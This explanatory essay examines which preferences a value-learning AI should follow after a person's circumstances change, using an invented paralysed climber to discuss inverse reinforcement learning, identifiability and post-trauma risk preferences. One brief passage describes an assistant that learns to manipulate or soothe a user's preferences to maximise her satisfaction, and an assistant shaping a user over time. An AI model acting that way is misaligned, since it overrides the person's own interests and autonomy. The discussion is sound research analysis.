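# Which Preferences Should a Value-Learning System Trust After a Person's Circumstances Change?

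## The problem and the three candidate answers

Value learning is the inference of what a person wants or values from data such as their choices, words or ratings, so that an AI system can act on the result. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people would want, mostly treat these wants and values as stable. But someone may want different things after an injury, a bereavement, a trauma or a slow adjustment to new conditions. A system with records from before and after the change then has to act on the earlier preferences, the later ones, or whatever the person would endorse after thinking it over.

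Medicine has a version of this problem. According to the literature reviewed in *Maintaining hope after a disabling stroke*, healthy people often say they would refuse a treatment that could leave them significantly disabled, while stroke survivors with significant disabilities report a better quality of life than anyone anticipated. These are different groups of people, so the contrast doesn't prove that any one person changed their mind. It still complicates the decision for a doctor whose unconscious patient once said "never keep me alive like that".

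Ana, an invented example, is a climber whose AI assistant has ten years of her bookings, purchases, messages and training logs. A month before her accident, she hears that an acquaintance has broken his back and writes to a friend that in his place she would spend everything she had to walk again. She has never said anything else on the subject. Asked to rate her life out of ten, she gives it an 8.

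Ana is 34 when a fall paralyses her from the waist down. Three months later she is in a rehabilitation hospital with an insurance payment of 300,000 euros. A private clinic offers an experimental treatment for 200,000 that might restore some movement in her legs, but might also leave her with more pain and less sensation. She could instead put the money and her energy into adapting her home and training for a new career. She tells the assistant to book the clinic, won't look at the plans for the house, and rates her life at 3. The clinic then stops accepting new patients.

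Five years after the fall, Ana is 39, lives in an adapted flat and draws maps of mountain routes for a living. Her rating is back at 8. She wants to use her remaining 200,000 euros to start her own map business. The clinic offers her a place, and she is inclined to say no. How should the assistant help her divide her money and effort between pursuing recovery and building a life with the disability?

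### What a value-learning system takes in and puts out

The inputs can be very broad. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts as evidence about a person's preferences their choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions, among other things. The output is a reward function, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a number, or more cautiously a spread of probabilities over many possible reward functions. In the version Russell describes, the machine starts with a prior distribution and updates it as it observes the person. In symbols, with R for a reward function and D for the data:

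$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The system then picks the plan that scores best under what it has learned. To compute P(D | R) it needs a model of how someone with reward function R would behave. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise. It makes the probability of a choice c grow with that choice's expected utility:

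$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. Inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, often relies on a model like this.

Neither formula accounts for when a choice was made. Suppose the assistant has logged 1,000 evenings from before the fall on which Ana could either train or study, and she trained on 900 of them. It has logged 100 such evenings from after the fall, and she trained on 20. A system that fits one fixed reward function to all these evenings will estimate that she picks training 84% of the time (920 out of 1,100), because most of the data comes from before the fall. It will infer that she strongly prefers training, which was true at 33, and treat most of the recent evenings as noise, even though at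 39 she strongly prefers study.

This assumption is the norm. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the comparisons. They then train the assistant to score well on that model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the canonical recipe. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most such pipelines still train one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons, and so assume that preferences are stable and alike across people.

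There are decent reasons to use a single function. It yields a definite best plan, and developers can collect the data once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that static preferences are a reasonable assumption when the interaction is short. They also point out that raters in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, say helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want out of life. Neither condition holds for Ana's assistant, which has assisted her for fifteen years and has to work out what she wants out of life.

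### The three answers

*Earlier preferences* are those Ana held before the fall. The first reason to follow them is that she formed them over many years, with all her options open and without the influence of pain or loss. Carroll and colleagues describe a more technical reason. If the system's objective ignores any later change in the person, the system should have no incentive to cause such changes, though they argue that this reasoning fails in some cases. In practice, Ana's records from before the fall contain only one message about life in a wheelchair, sent to a friend. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so a system has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample.

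*Later preferences* are those she holds at a stated date after the change. The date is necessary because Ana's view of the clinic at three months differs from her view at five years, and only the earlier view matches the message from before the fall. The first reason to follow later preferences is that the person who has them is the one who will live with the result. She may also know more. One intuition that Carroll and colleagues collect is that hindsight is the best judge, since people generally refine their wants over time.

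*Reflectively endorsed preferences* are those Ana would stand by after informed and unhurried consideration. What she says on a given day can be affected by a bad night or a wrong figure, and she would presumably want such errors corrected before anyone spent 200,000 euros based on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard relying on endorsed preferences as a partial solution, which works when a person has changed by learning something. When the person's values have changed, they argue, the new preferences may not be better informed than the old in any sense, and Ana at 33 and Ana at 39 could each reflect carefully and still disagree.

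The answers can also be mixed. Russell asks whether a machine should help "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H", where H is the human in a given year. But averaging isn't always possible, since paying half of the clinic's fee, for example, buys no treatment.

Much of the alignment literature on this subject concerns changes the AI system itself causes. In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction could learn to soothe her health worries instead of encouraging better habits. Ana's assistant did not cause her accident, so nobody can dismiss her new preferences as the product of machine influence. But it chooses what to show her in hospital, and five years of such choices could have partly shaped who she is at 39.

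### Five things that can change

"Her preferences changed" can describe quite different events, and they call for different responses.

Ana's fall changes her *options* in an afternoon, so when she stops booking climbing trips that week, the assistant can't infer how much she would like to climb. If she later stops wanting what she can't have, philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and whether it deserves less trust is disputed.

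*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) separates beliefs, which are states about how the world is, from states that aim to bring something about, and counts only the latter as preferences. A change in belief can still reverse a decision when preferences stay the same. Suppose Ana values the life she could build with the money at 1, walking again at 4, and a failed treatment at 0. The clinic is worth trying if its chance of success is above 25%. At three months she has read the brochure and believes the chance is 40%, which makes the treatment worth 1.6, so she would choose it. By 39 she has read the published results and believes the chance is 5%, which makes the treatment worth 0.2, so she would decline it.

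Her *tastes* may have changed as well. She now loves drawing maps for its own sake and no longer cares much about summits. This change may not reach her deepest preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values such as achievement or security. Ana may no longer think of herself as a climber but still value mastering something difficult in the mountains, as she always has. Described this way, her values never changed, and a system that had learned them at that level might have handled the injury better than one that had learned "likes climbing".

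*Capacity to decide* is a separate matter. In her second week in hospital, Ana has an infection and is delirious for three days, during which she tells the assistant to sell her flat. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the statute for England and Wales, treats someone as unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision by any means. While delirious, Ana fails at least one of these tests. At three months, when she is miserable and set on the clinic, she probably passes all four because grief is not one of the criteria, though her decision may still be a poor one.

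Last, the *words and scales* can change. Ana's 8 at 39 may not mean what her 8 meant at 33. Health researchers call this response shift. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, give the standard definition: a change in the meaning of someone's self-evaluation because their internal standards have moved (recalibration), they weigh its parts differently (reprioritisation), or they have redefined what they are rating (reconceptualisation). The name comes from education research. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts that in 1979 Howard and colleagues found that people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, although they said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard explained this as a shift in their standard for dogmatism.

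In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013) interviewed 44 Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries, people in nearly Ana's position. The first interview was about 11 weeks after the injury, and the last was some months after they had gone home. The patients marked their health on a line from death to perfect health. They also did a time trade-off, saying how many of their remaining years they would give up to live the rest in perfect health. The average on the line barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.65. In the trade-off it rose from 0.43 to 0.69, meaning that patients would at first have given up 57% of their remaining years but later only 31%. The researchers attribute the flat result to recalibration, in which the points on the line can come to mean something different to the patient. The trade-off avoids this problem because it uses years, whose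 length is fixed. This explanation is plausible, but with 44 people and widely scattered answers, others are possible.

Probably little of Ana's recovery from 3 to 8 is an artefact of this kind. Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies and found that 130 had detected some response shift, but most of the median recalibration effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings out of ten have a standard deviation of about two points, that is about half a point. These are medians across groups, though, and one person could shift by far more. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout count recalibration as measurement error and the other two components of response shift as real adaptation, while other researchers count recalibration as adaptation too. Reprioritisation looks much like a change of taste.

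The evidence suggests that the assistant would struggle to tell these five apart from Ana's choices alone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people in three to five sessions, within about two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases. The 404 people they analysed changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time on average. Some relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. A system should ignore that change if they were tired, but follow it if they were working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and that a system would also need people's reasons.

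### Choice, feeling, well-being and entitlement

Even if we knew everything that had changed in Ana, we would still have four questions about her, and an answer to one might not apply to another.

Ana chooses the clinic at three months and the business at five years. Her ratings are some evidence of how she feels, subject to the doubts above. The word "preference" is used for both choices and feelings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three things it can mean: a disposition to choose, a liking, and an all-things-considered judgement that one option is better. Ana could judge on balance that she ought to try the treatment, but dread it and not book it.

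What is good for her is a separate question, unless a person's good consists in getting what they prefer, which many philosophers deny. If the treatment would have failed and left her in constant pain, it would have been bad for her at three months however much she wanted it.

What others owe Ana doesn't depend on whether she is content. The insurer owed her 300,000 euros because of the injury and the terms of her policy, and her contentment at 39 doesn't entitle it to any of the money back. If her employer has a duty to provide a ramp, it still has that duty after she stops minding the back entrance. The fact that she was owed the money also doesn't help her assistant judge whether she should spend it on the clinic.

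## What choices reveal once the options have changed

Most of what Ana's assistant knows about her comes from her behaviour. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. If Ana went climbing when she could have played chess instead, we can infer that she preferred climbing. This inference requires that both options were available to her.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this idea to long sequences of choices, in which what Ana does today affects what she can do tomorrow. The program needs a description of her world: the situations she can be in, the actions open to her in each one, and the odds of where each action leads. It tries out a reward function, works out how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the result with Ana's actual record, and adjusts the reward function until the two match as well as possible. Rawat and Rust (2026),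 in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists arrived separately at essentially the Boltzmann model introduced earlier. Written out in full, this noisy-choice formula is:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta u(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta u(b))}$$

Here u(a) is what action a is worth to Ana, including its later consequences, and β is again her reliability in choosing. The sum runs over the options b available to her. Economists usually assume she always picks the best option, but partly for reasons an observer can't see, such as a sore finger or a friend's invitation. Computer scientists tend to build some randomness directly into the model of her choices.

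The method can work very well. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, researchers fitted a reward function to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a map shows the roads a driver could have taken. Nobody has a similar record of what Ana could do with her evenings, and her fall changed those options.

### An evening with only one option

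Suppose that Ana has two ways to spend an evening: climbing, worth 2 to her, and chess, worth 0. With β = 1, the probability that she climbs before the fall is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

After the fall only chess is available, and she plays it ten evenings in a row.

An assistant that still counts climbing among Ana's options will treat her ten evenings of chess as ten refusals to climb. The probability that she would choose chess on any given evening is 12% if climbing is still worth 2 to her and 88% if it is now worth −2. Each evening of chess therefore multiplies the odds in favour of −2 by about 7.4, and ten evenings multiply them by about 485 million. Even an assistant that was initially very sure Ana loved climbing would conclude that she has stopped liking it.

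If the assistant treats climbing as unavailable, the sum has only one term, so the probability that she chooses chess is e⁰/e⁰ = 1, whether climbing is worth 2, −2 or 200 to her. The assistant's estimate of that value therefore stays where it was before the fall, however many evenings she spends playing chess.

If the assistant treats her tastes as fixed, it will be as confident when she is 39 as it was when she was 34 that climbing is worth 2, which seems too confident. It could instead assume that the value drifts at random, say with a standard deviation of 0.2 a month. After 60 months, the standard deviation would be 0.2 × √60, or about 1.5. The best guess would still be 2, but anything from −1 to 5 would be plausible. That seems more accurate, although the rate of drift is itself a guess that observing her chess evenings can't improve.

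In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In their introductory example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheap ones will infer that she likes flashy packaging. They then ran simulations in which a person showed a robot a route through a small grid containing lava, and the robot was wrong about which routes the person could have shown.

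The median loss from these errors was zero, because the robot often chose an equally good route anyway. The large losses came when only the robot thought the best route was possible, and the person also had routes missing from the robot's list. In the worst case, the person's choice looks like the worst one on the list, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

Ana could easily end up in that situation. An assistant that still lists climbing among her options probably doesn't list handcycling, which she can now do. The missing option is the easier error to catch. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can detect that its model is wrong when it sees someone do what it took to be impossible, and can then fall back on something safe. When Ana books a handcycle, the assistant can tell that its list is out of date, but it gets no such evidence when an option has closed.

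### Inferring what is closed

The assistant could ask Ana what she can still do, or pick it up from conversation, as current chat assistants might. For robots, researchers have developed methods that infer from behaviour which options are closed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The program starts with a known reward function and computes the best behaviour under it. If its route crosses a place the person avoids, the program marks that place as forbidden and computes again, until its behaviour matches hers. If someone who likes short routes keeps walking around a square, the square is probably closed. To avoid forbidding every place she never visited, the program looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains what she did.

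This requires knowing the reward function, which is what Ana's assistant is unsure of. It will infer that climbing is unavailable to her if it assumes she still loves it, or that she has lost interest if it assumes she can still climb. Some programs try to infer both rewards and constraints together, but Liu and colleagues report that infinitely many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Researchers can force a unique answer by restricting the mathematical form of both, but that answer may still be wrong about Ana.

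Data from several people can help distinguish constraints from preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, while assuming that everyone faces the same physical constraints. If a dozen wheelchair users with different tastes all avoid one entrance, it probably has steps. But the method looks for constraints only among places nobody visited, so it would not flag the crag, which the other climbers in Ana's old records still visit.

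*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead has the program seek out informative demonstrations so that it needs fewer of them. The method is designed to recover constraints, not rewards. For Ana, the equivalent would be asking "Can you get into the climbing centre?", which is much easier to answer than "How much do you still want to climb?"

These programs may also learn something other than the constraint itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) is named after the set of situations in which a failure can no longer be avoided. Ana avoids steps, and she also avoids a steep ramp that ends in steps because she might not be able to stop halfway. With better brakes she could use more of the ramp, so a boundary learned with her old wheelchair could be wrong for a new one.

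It also matters whether the assistant stores what it learned as a constraint or as a dislike. In a version of Liu and colleagues' two-route example with numbers added, the short route is worth 10 and the long one 9, yet the person always takes the long one. An assistant can explain this either by marking the short route as closed or by giving it a penalty of 2, which lowers its value to 8. If the long route then deteriorates and is worth only 7, an assistant that stored a closure still takes it, while one that stored a penalty switches to the short route.

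Suppose the clinic's treatment had some chance of letting Ana climb again. An assistant that had stored "she can't climb" would count this as a possible gain. One that had stored "she dislikes climbing" would give it zero or negative value, even though both would have predicted her five years of chess equally well.

### Many reward functions fit one record

Even with a complete and correct list of a person's options, many different preferences could explain their choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal, and found that the set is large. It always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, since every behaviour is then equally good. They suggested rules of thumb for choosing among these functions, such as taking the one under which the observed behaviour beats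 the alternatives by the widest margin.

The noisy-choice formula usually rules out the all-zero function, because that function predicts random choices. But the formula depends only on the differences in value between options. Ana climbs 88% of the time whether climbing is worth 7 and chess 5, or climbing 2 and chess 0. Her choices therefore can't show whether her evenings as a whole have got better or worse since the fall.

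Economists often deal with this by fixing the value of one action in every situation, for example by assuming that an evening at home is always worth 0. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If pain has made evenings at home worse, Ana will go out to her map-drawing class more often, and the model will fit her behaviour perfectly but wrongly give the class a higher value, as if she had grown fonder of maps.

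A further ambiguity arises when one action leads to another. Suppose that before the fall, an evening of training always led to a weekend on a summit, while an evening at home was worth 0 and led nowhere. After the fall Ana can still train her arms, but no summit follows. Here are two reward functions, with β = 1:

| What Ana values | Training is worth | Summit is worth | Chance she trains before the fall | Chance she trains after the fall |
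|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the summit | −1 | 5 | 98% | 27% |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 98% | 73% |

Before the fall, training and the summit together come to 4 in both rows, so ten years of records can't separate them. After the fall they make very different predictions. Rawat and Rust give the general form. Take any reward function r, and any function h that assigns a number to each situation. Then the reward function

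$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

predicts the same behaviour as r. Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, p gives the odds of getting from one to the other, and δ is the weight on the future. (In the table, h is 2 when Ana is ready for a summit and 0 otherwise, and δ is 1.) The equivalence holds only while p stays the same, and an injury changes p.

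This suggests the injury could be useful to the assistant. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. Ana's life before and after the fall might provide two such environments. If she trains on 27% of evenings after the fall, she would seem to have mainly valued the summit all along.

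But the proof assumes the same reward function in both environments. If Ana used to enjoy training for its own sake and has since stopped enjoying it, she would leave the same record. The assistant can't use the same evenings both to learn what she wanted before the injury, which requires assuming that her wants stayed the same, and to find out whether her wants changed, which requires assuming that it already knew what they were.

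*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that people behave consistently. It models a person who is still learning to act well in an environment, proves guarantees for inferring their reward function in some cases, and shows that no guarantee is possible in others. Ana is in this position for part of her first year, when she doesn't yet know which outings will exhaust her, so her early choices are poor evidence of what she likes. However, the model assumes that the person's reward function stays the same, so it covers Ana getting better at pursuing what she wants but not coming to want something else.

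People's standards can change too. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that people who rate a program while it learns at first reward it for trying and later expect results. In two of the three games it examined, similar stretches of play clearly did not get similar ratings. This is consistent with a shift in standards, but careless rating would produce much the same pattern.

Another approach is to record response times as well as choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a system that learns from choices alone can't adapt to every new person's reward function, and that adding response times removes this particular obstacle. In its model, noisy evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the difference in value between the options, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. A quick answer therefore suggests a strong preference. This could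 help the assistant measure how much more Ana likes maps than chess, provided it doesn't mistake slowness caused by her painkillers for indecision. It would still learn nothing about climbing, because climbing is never one of her options.

### Telling wants from mistakes

The discussion so far assumes that the noisy-choice formula correctly describes how Ana gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

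At three months, Ana refused to look at the plans for her house. She may not want an adapted house, or she may want one but find the plans too upsetting to look at. More records of the same refusal won't help distinguish between these explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally do, doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. In one description, Ana has no wants at all, and her planner just lists what she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Both are about as short as a description of her behaviour can be.

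Every sensible description of Ana also has a reversed version, in which she wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few characters to the description, so we can't use simplicity to tell the two apart.

For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible description must be longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their support is partly that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on this conjecture. The ambiguity it shows, unlike the one in the training example, may remain even when the observer sees the person in more environments.

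Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. This is manageable in everyday life because people share many of these assumptions. Nobody would suggest that Ana wanted to fall, for example. But people agree much less about how to interpret her choices after the fall. One friend may think that grief distorted her judgement at three months, while another thinks she saw her loss clearly then and has since talked herself out of it. Her choices fit both views, so an assistant could be built on either.

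### When health changes what money is worth

Ana used to spend a lot on travel and now spends very little. This needn't mean that her preferences have changed, because the same money may simply do less for her in poor health. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of spending varies with a condition such as health. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2009), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, write it like this:

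$$U(C,S) = \gamma_0 S + (1 + \gamma_1 S)\,u(C)$$

C is spending, and S is 0 in good health and 1 in poor health. The term γ₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on spending, and γ₁ is the change in what each extra euro is worth. γ₁ could be negative, because travel is less enjoyable for someone who is ill, or positive, because help at home becomes more valuable.

Finkelstein and colleagues considered estimating γ₁ from choices but saw serious obstacles. How much health insurance people buy also depends on how they feel about risk, and how much they spend after falling ill also depends on how much they want to leave to their children. They instead used reported happiness from a long-running survey of older Americans. They limited the sample to people with health insurance and no income from work, so that illness wouldn't also change what those people could afford. They tested whether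 people with higher long-term incomes lost more happiness when their health got worse. If so, money added less to people's happiness when they were in poor health.

In their 2009 draft, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases was associated with an 11% fall in the value of an extra unit of spending (95% confidence interval 2% to 17%). If illness changes how people use the happiness scale, the effect cancels out in the comparison between rich and poor unless the change differs by income.

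Still, the estimate is for older people with chronic diseases, so it doesn't give a figure for a 39-year-old with a spinal cord injury. Earlier findings also conflict. Finkelstein and colleagues cite one study that found money becomes more valuable in poor health. Others they cite used hypothetical questions, and the results ranged from no effect to a fall of more than 90% in the value of money.

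More importantly, Ana's assistant can't conclude that her preferences changed just because her spending did, since a fixed utility function can produce different spending before and after an injury. γ₀ is the same whichever purchase she makes, so it doesn't affect what she buys. The assistant therefore can't tell from her shopping how much worse, if at all, the injury has made her life.

The clinic is unusual because it offers a gamble between states of health, so her decision about it does carry information about how much she would give to walk. But the decision also depends on her beliefs about the odds, and an observer can't separate the two influences without outside information.

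### Counting only choices that don't conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) seek a standard of welfare based directly on people's choices, without any theory of the wants behind them. Some other economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to remove the mistakes and recover an underlying rational preference.

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature that may affect what the person chooses but that a planner acting for her would not treat as relevant. Examples include the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and which option is the default. They say x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. They prove that this relation has no cycles and that no other rule that always respects choice can settle more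 comparisons.

Applying this to Ana requires holding her beliefs constant, because Bernheim and Rangel treat a person's information as part of the options she faces. A clinic with a 40% chance of success and a clinic with a 5% chance are different options, so choosing the first does not conflict with refusing the second. Suppose that at three months she would have booked the clinic even at 5%. At both three months and five years, she can spend the money on the clinic, spend it on a new career, or leave it in the bank. She picks the clinic at three months and the career at five years.

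She never leaves the money in the bank when the clinic or the career is available, so the rule ranks that option below both. But she chose the clinic over the career once and the career over the clinic once, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. The assistant can therefore use the rule to reject leaving the money in the bank, but not to decide between the clinic and the career, which is the decision that matters.

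Bernheim and Rangel accept this result. They discuss someone who prefers one option in advance and another at the time, and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". They do let an analyst discard some choices first, such as those made in confusion. Few people would object to discarding the instruction Ana gave, while delirious, to sell her flat. It is much more contentious to discard her choice at three months because she was grieving, or her choice at five years because she had got used to her situation. Discarding either one would resolve the conflict, but the reason for doing so would have to come from something other than her choices.

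The analyst might instead deny that the injury is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person experiences, so a preference for food when hungry doesn't conflict with a preference for none when full. They suggest asking whether the condition would remain if someone else made the decision. Ana would still be paralysed if her doctor chose for her, so by this test paralysis is part of her experience. That could remove a conflict between what she chose for herself before the fall and what she chooses now. It doesn't remove the conflict between her choices at three months and five years, because she was paralysed at both. Those choices differ mainly in when she made them and her state of mind, and the time of a choice is one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples of an ancillary condition.

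## How far preferences move after bereavement, disaster and trauma

Ana chose the clinic at three months and the business at five years. To decide how much weight to give each choice, her assistant would need to know how much a shock usually changes people's preferences and whether the change lasts. Economists have mostly measured this for willingness to take risks. That preference matters for Ana because the clinic is a gamble, although the studies concern wars, floods and earthquakes, not spinal injuries.

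### Risk-taking after war and disaster

Voors, Nillesen and colleagues (2012), in *Violent conflict and behavior*, studied 300 household heads in 35 rural communities in Burundi, 24 of which had seen violence during the civil war. In 2009, several years after the fighting, they offered people choices between a sure sum and a 30% chance of winning 2,000 francs, more than a day's wages. They scored the answers from 0 (cautious) to 3 (risk-seeking). For each 1% of a community's population killed in the war, the score was about 0.06 higher. People from a community that had lost a tenth of its members would therefore score about 0.6 higher, or nearly half a standard deviation. When the choices involved losing money instead of winning it, exposure to violence made no clear difference.

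In Indonesia the effect went the other way. Cameron and Shah (2013), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, had about 1,550 people in 120 villages choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed day's wage to a chance of winning several times that. Overall, 17% chose one of the two riskiest gambles, but people in villages that had suffered a flood or earthquake in the previous three years were 7 percentage points less likely to. None of these disasters had killed anyone in the villages studied.

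Violence can also make people more cautious. In *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* (2019), Jakiela and Ozier used a survey of more than 5,000 young people that Kenya's post-election violence had interrupted. They found that the violence sharply increased risk aversion.

*Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) compares 3,221 people's answers to a national survey taken one or two months before the 2011 earthquake in Japan and again ten or eleven months after it. The survey asked what they would pay for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Across the whole sample, stronger shaking was not associated with any change in their answers. But men in the most strongly shaken places became more willing to take risks. Above a certain threshold, a tenfold increase in ground acceleration meant that men would pay about 3,000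 yen more for the ticket, roughly half the gap between men and women. The average before the earthquake was about 13,000 yen. Women showed a weak and unreliable shift towards caution. In the 2018 version, Hanaoka and colleagues report that the effect on men was almost as large five years later.

Only the Japanese study compares the same people's answers before and after the event, and this affected the result. When Hanaoka and colleagues used only the answers from after the earthquake, the effect on men disappeared. They found that cautious people had already tended to live where forecasters expected fewer severe earthquakes, so a comparison made only afterwards partly measures who lived where. Voors and colleagues had no measurements from before the war, and Cameron and Shah had none from before the floods. Both teams checked whether migration or differences between communities could explain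 their results and found little sign of it, but the Japanese study shows how such comparisons can mislead.

The Japanese study has a different weakness. Its sample included very few people from the coast, where the tsunami caused most of the deaths. The study therefore mostly measures the effect of living through a frightening earthquake, not of losing a home or a relative.

### Why the directions disagree

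Differences in beliefs may explain part of the disagreement. Cameron and Shah found that people who had recently been through a disaster overestimated the chance of another within a year. Someone who expects a flood has good reason to avoid other risks, even if her attitude to risk hasn't changed. In Burundi, Voors and colleagues found no sign that victims felt more or less safe than their neighbours. They suspect the war changed people's preferences, but acknowledge that their data can't rule out changes in beliefs or in village life.

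People's emotional state when they answer may also matter. In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in Afghanistan and used military records to see who lived near the site of an attack. Just before the risk questions, they asked a random third of participants to describe something that had frightened them in the past year. The others described a happy event or any event.

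Callen and colleagues then measured how much more people valued money when it was certain. On average, people valued 150 Afghanis, about a day's wage, more when it was certain, by the equivalent of an extra 37-percentage-point chance of winning 450. Among the 816 people analysed, living near an attack made no clear difference by itself, and neither did recalling a fear for people who lived away from the attacks. But the premium for certainty was about 6 percentage points higher for people who lived near an attack and had just recalled a fear. They conclude that violence had changed how easily a reminder could sway these people's choices, but had not changed their underlying risk preferences.

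This measure is disputed. In *Violence and Risk Preference*, a 2018 comment on the study, Vieider ran new experiments to separate a taste for certainty from random answering, and the results favoured random answering. Participants in the original study worked down two lists in which the chance of winning 450 rose row by row, and the researchers noted where they switched to the gamble. Someone who paid no attention and switched halfway down both lists would appear to have a premium of 50 points. Recalling a fear might therefore have made people near the attacks answer more erratically without increasing their taste for certainty.

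Averaging these results into one "effect of trauma on risk" and applying it to Ana would be a mistake, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The measured effects also look too small to explain her reversal. In the earlier example, she valued walking at four times the life she could build with the money, but to accept the 5% odds she believes in at 39, she would have to value it at more than 20 times that life. A change like the one in Japan might be enough to alter her decision if those two values were close.

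### Avoidance and a shortened future

Living near an attack is a crude measure of trauma, since many people exposed to violence never develop a disorder. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) affects choice in more specific ways. One of its defining symptoms is avoiding reminders of the event. The 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* also listed a "sense of a foreshortened future", in which someone doesn't expect to have a career, a marriage or a normal lifespan. The 2013 edition replaced this with a broader criterion about exaggerated negative beliefs and expectations.

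Avoidance can sustain itself. Someone who never goes back to a place doesn't find out that she could now bear it, so she keeps staying away. A value-learning system would probably infer a strong dislike from her long, consistent record of avoidance.

A sense of a foreshortened future makes people look as if they don't care about things that take time. Suppose that retraining would take Ana 1 unit of effort now and lead to a career worth 3 units to her in two years. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of being there to enjoy it, retraining is worth 2.7 to her and she signs up. If she feels she has only a 20% chance, it is worth 0.6 and she doesn't. An assistant that assumes she puts her chance at 90% will conclude from her refusal that the career is worth less than about 1.1 to her, when it is still worth 3.

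Some evidence links violence to later impatience. Voors and colleagues found that people from harder-hit communities wanted more money to wait two weeks for a payment, though this result was less consistent than their result for risk. They doubt that people feared being killed before the payment came, because the wait was short and the fighting had stopped years before.

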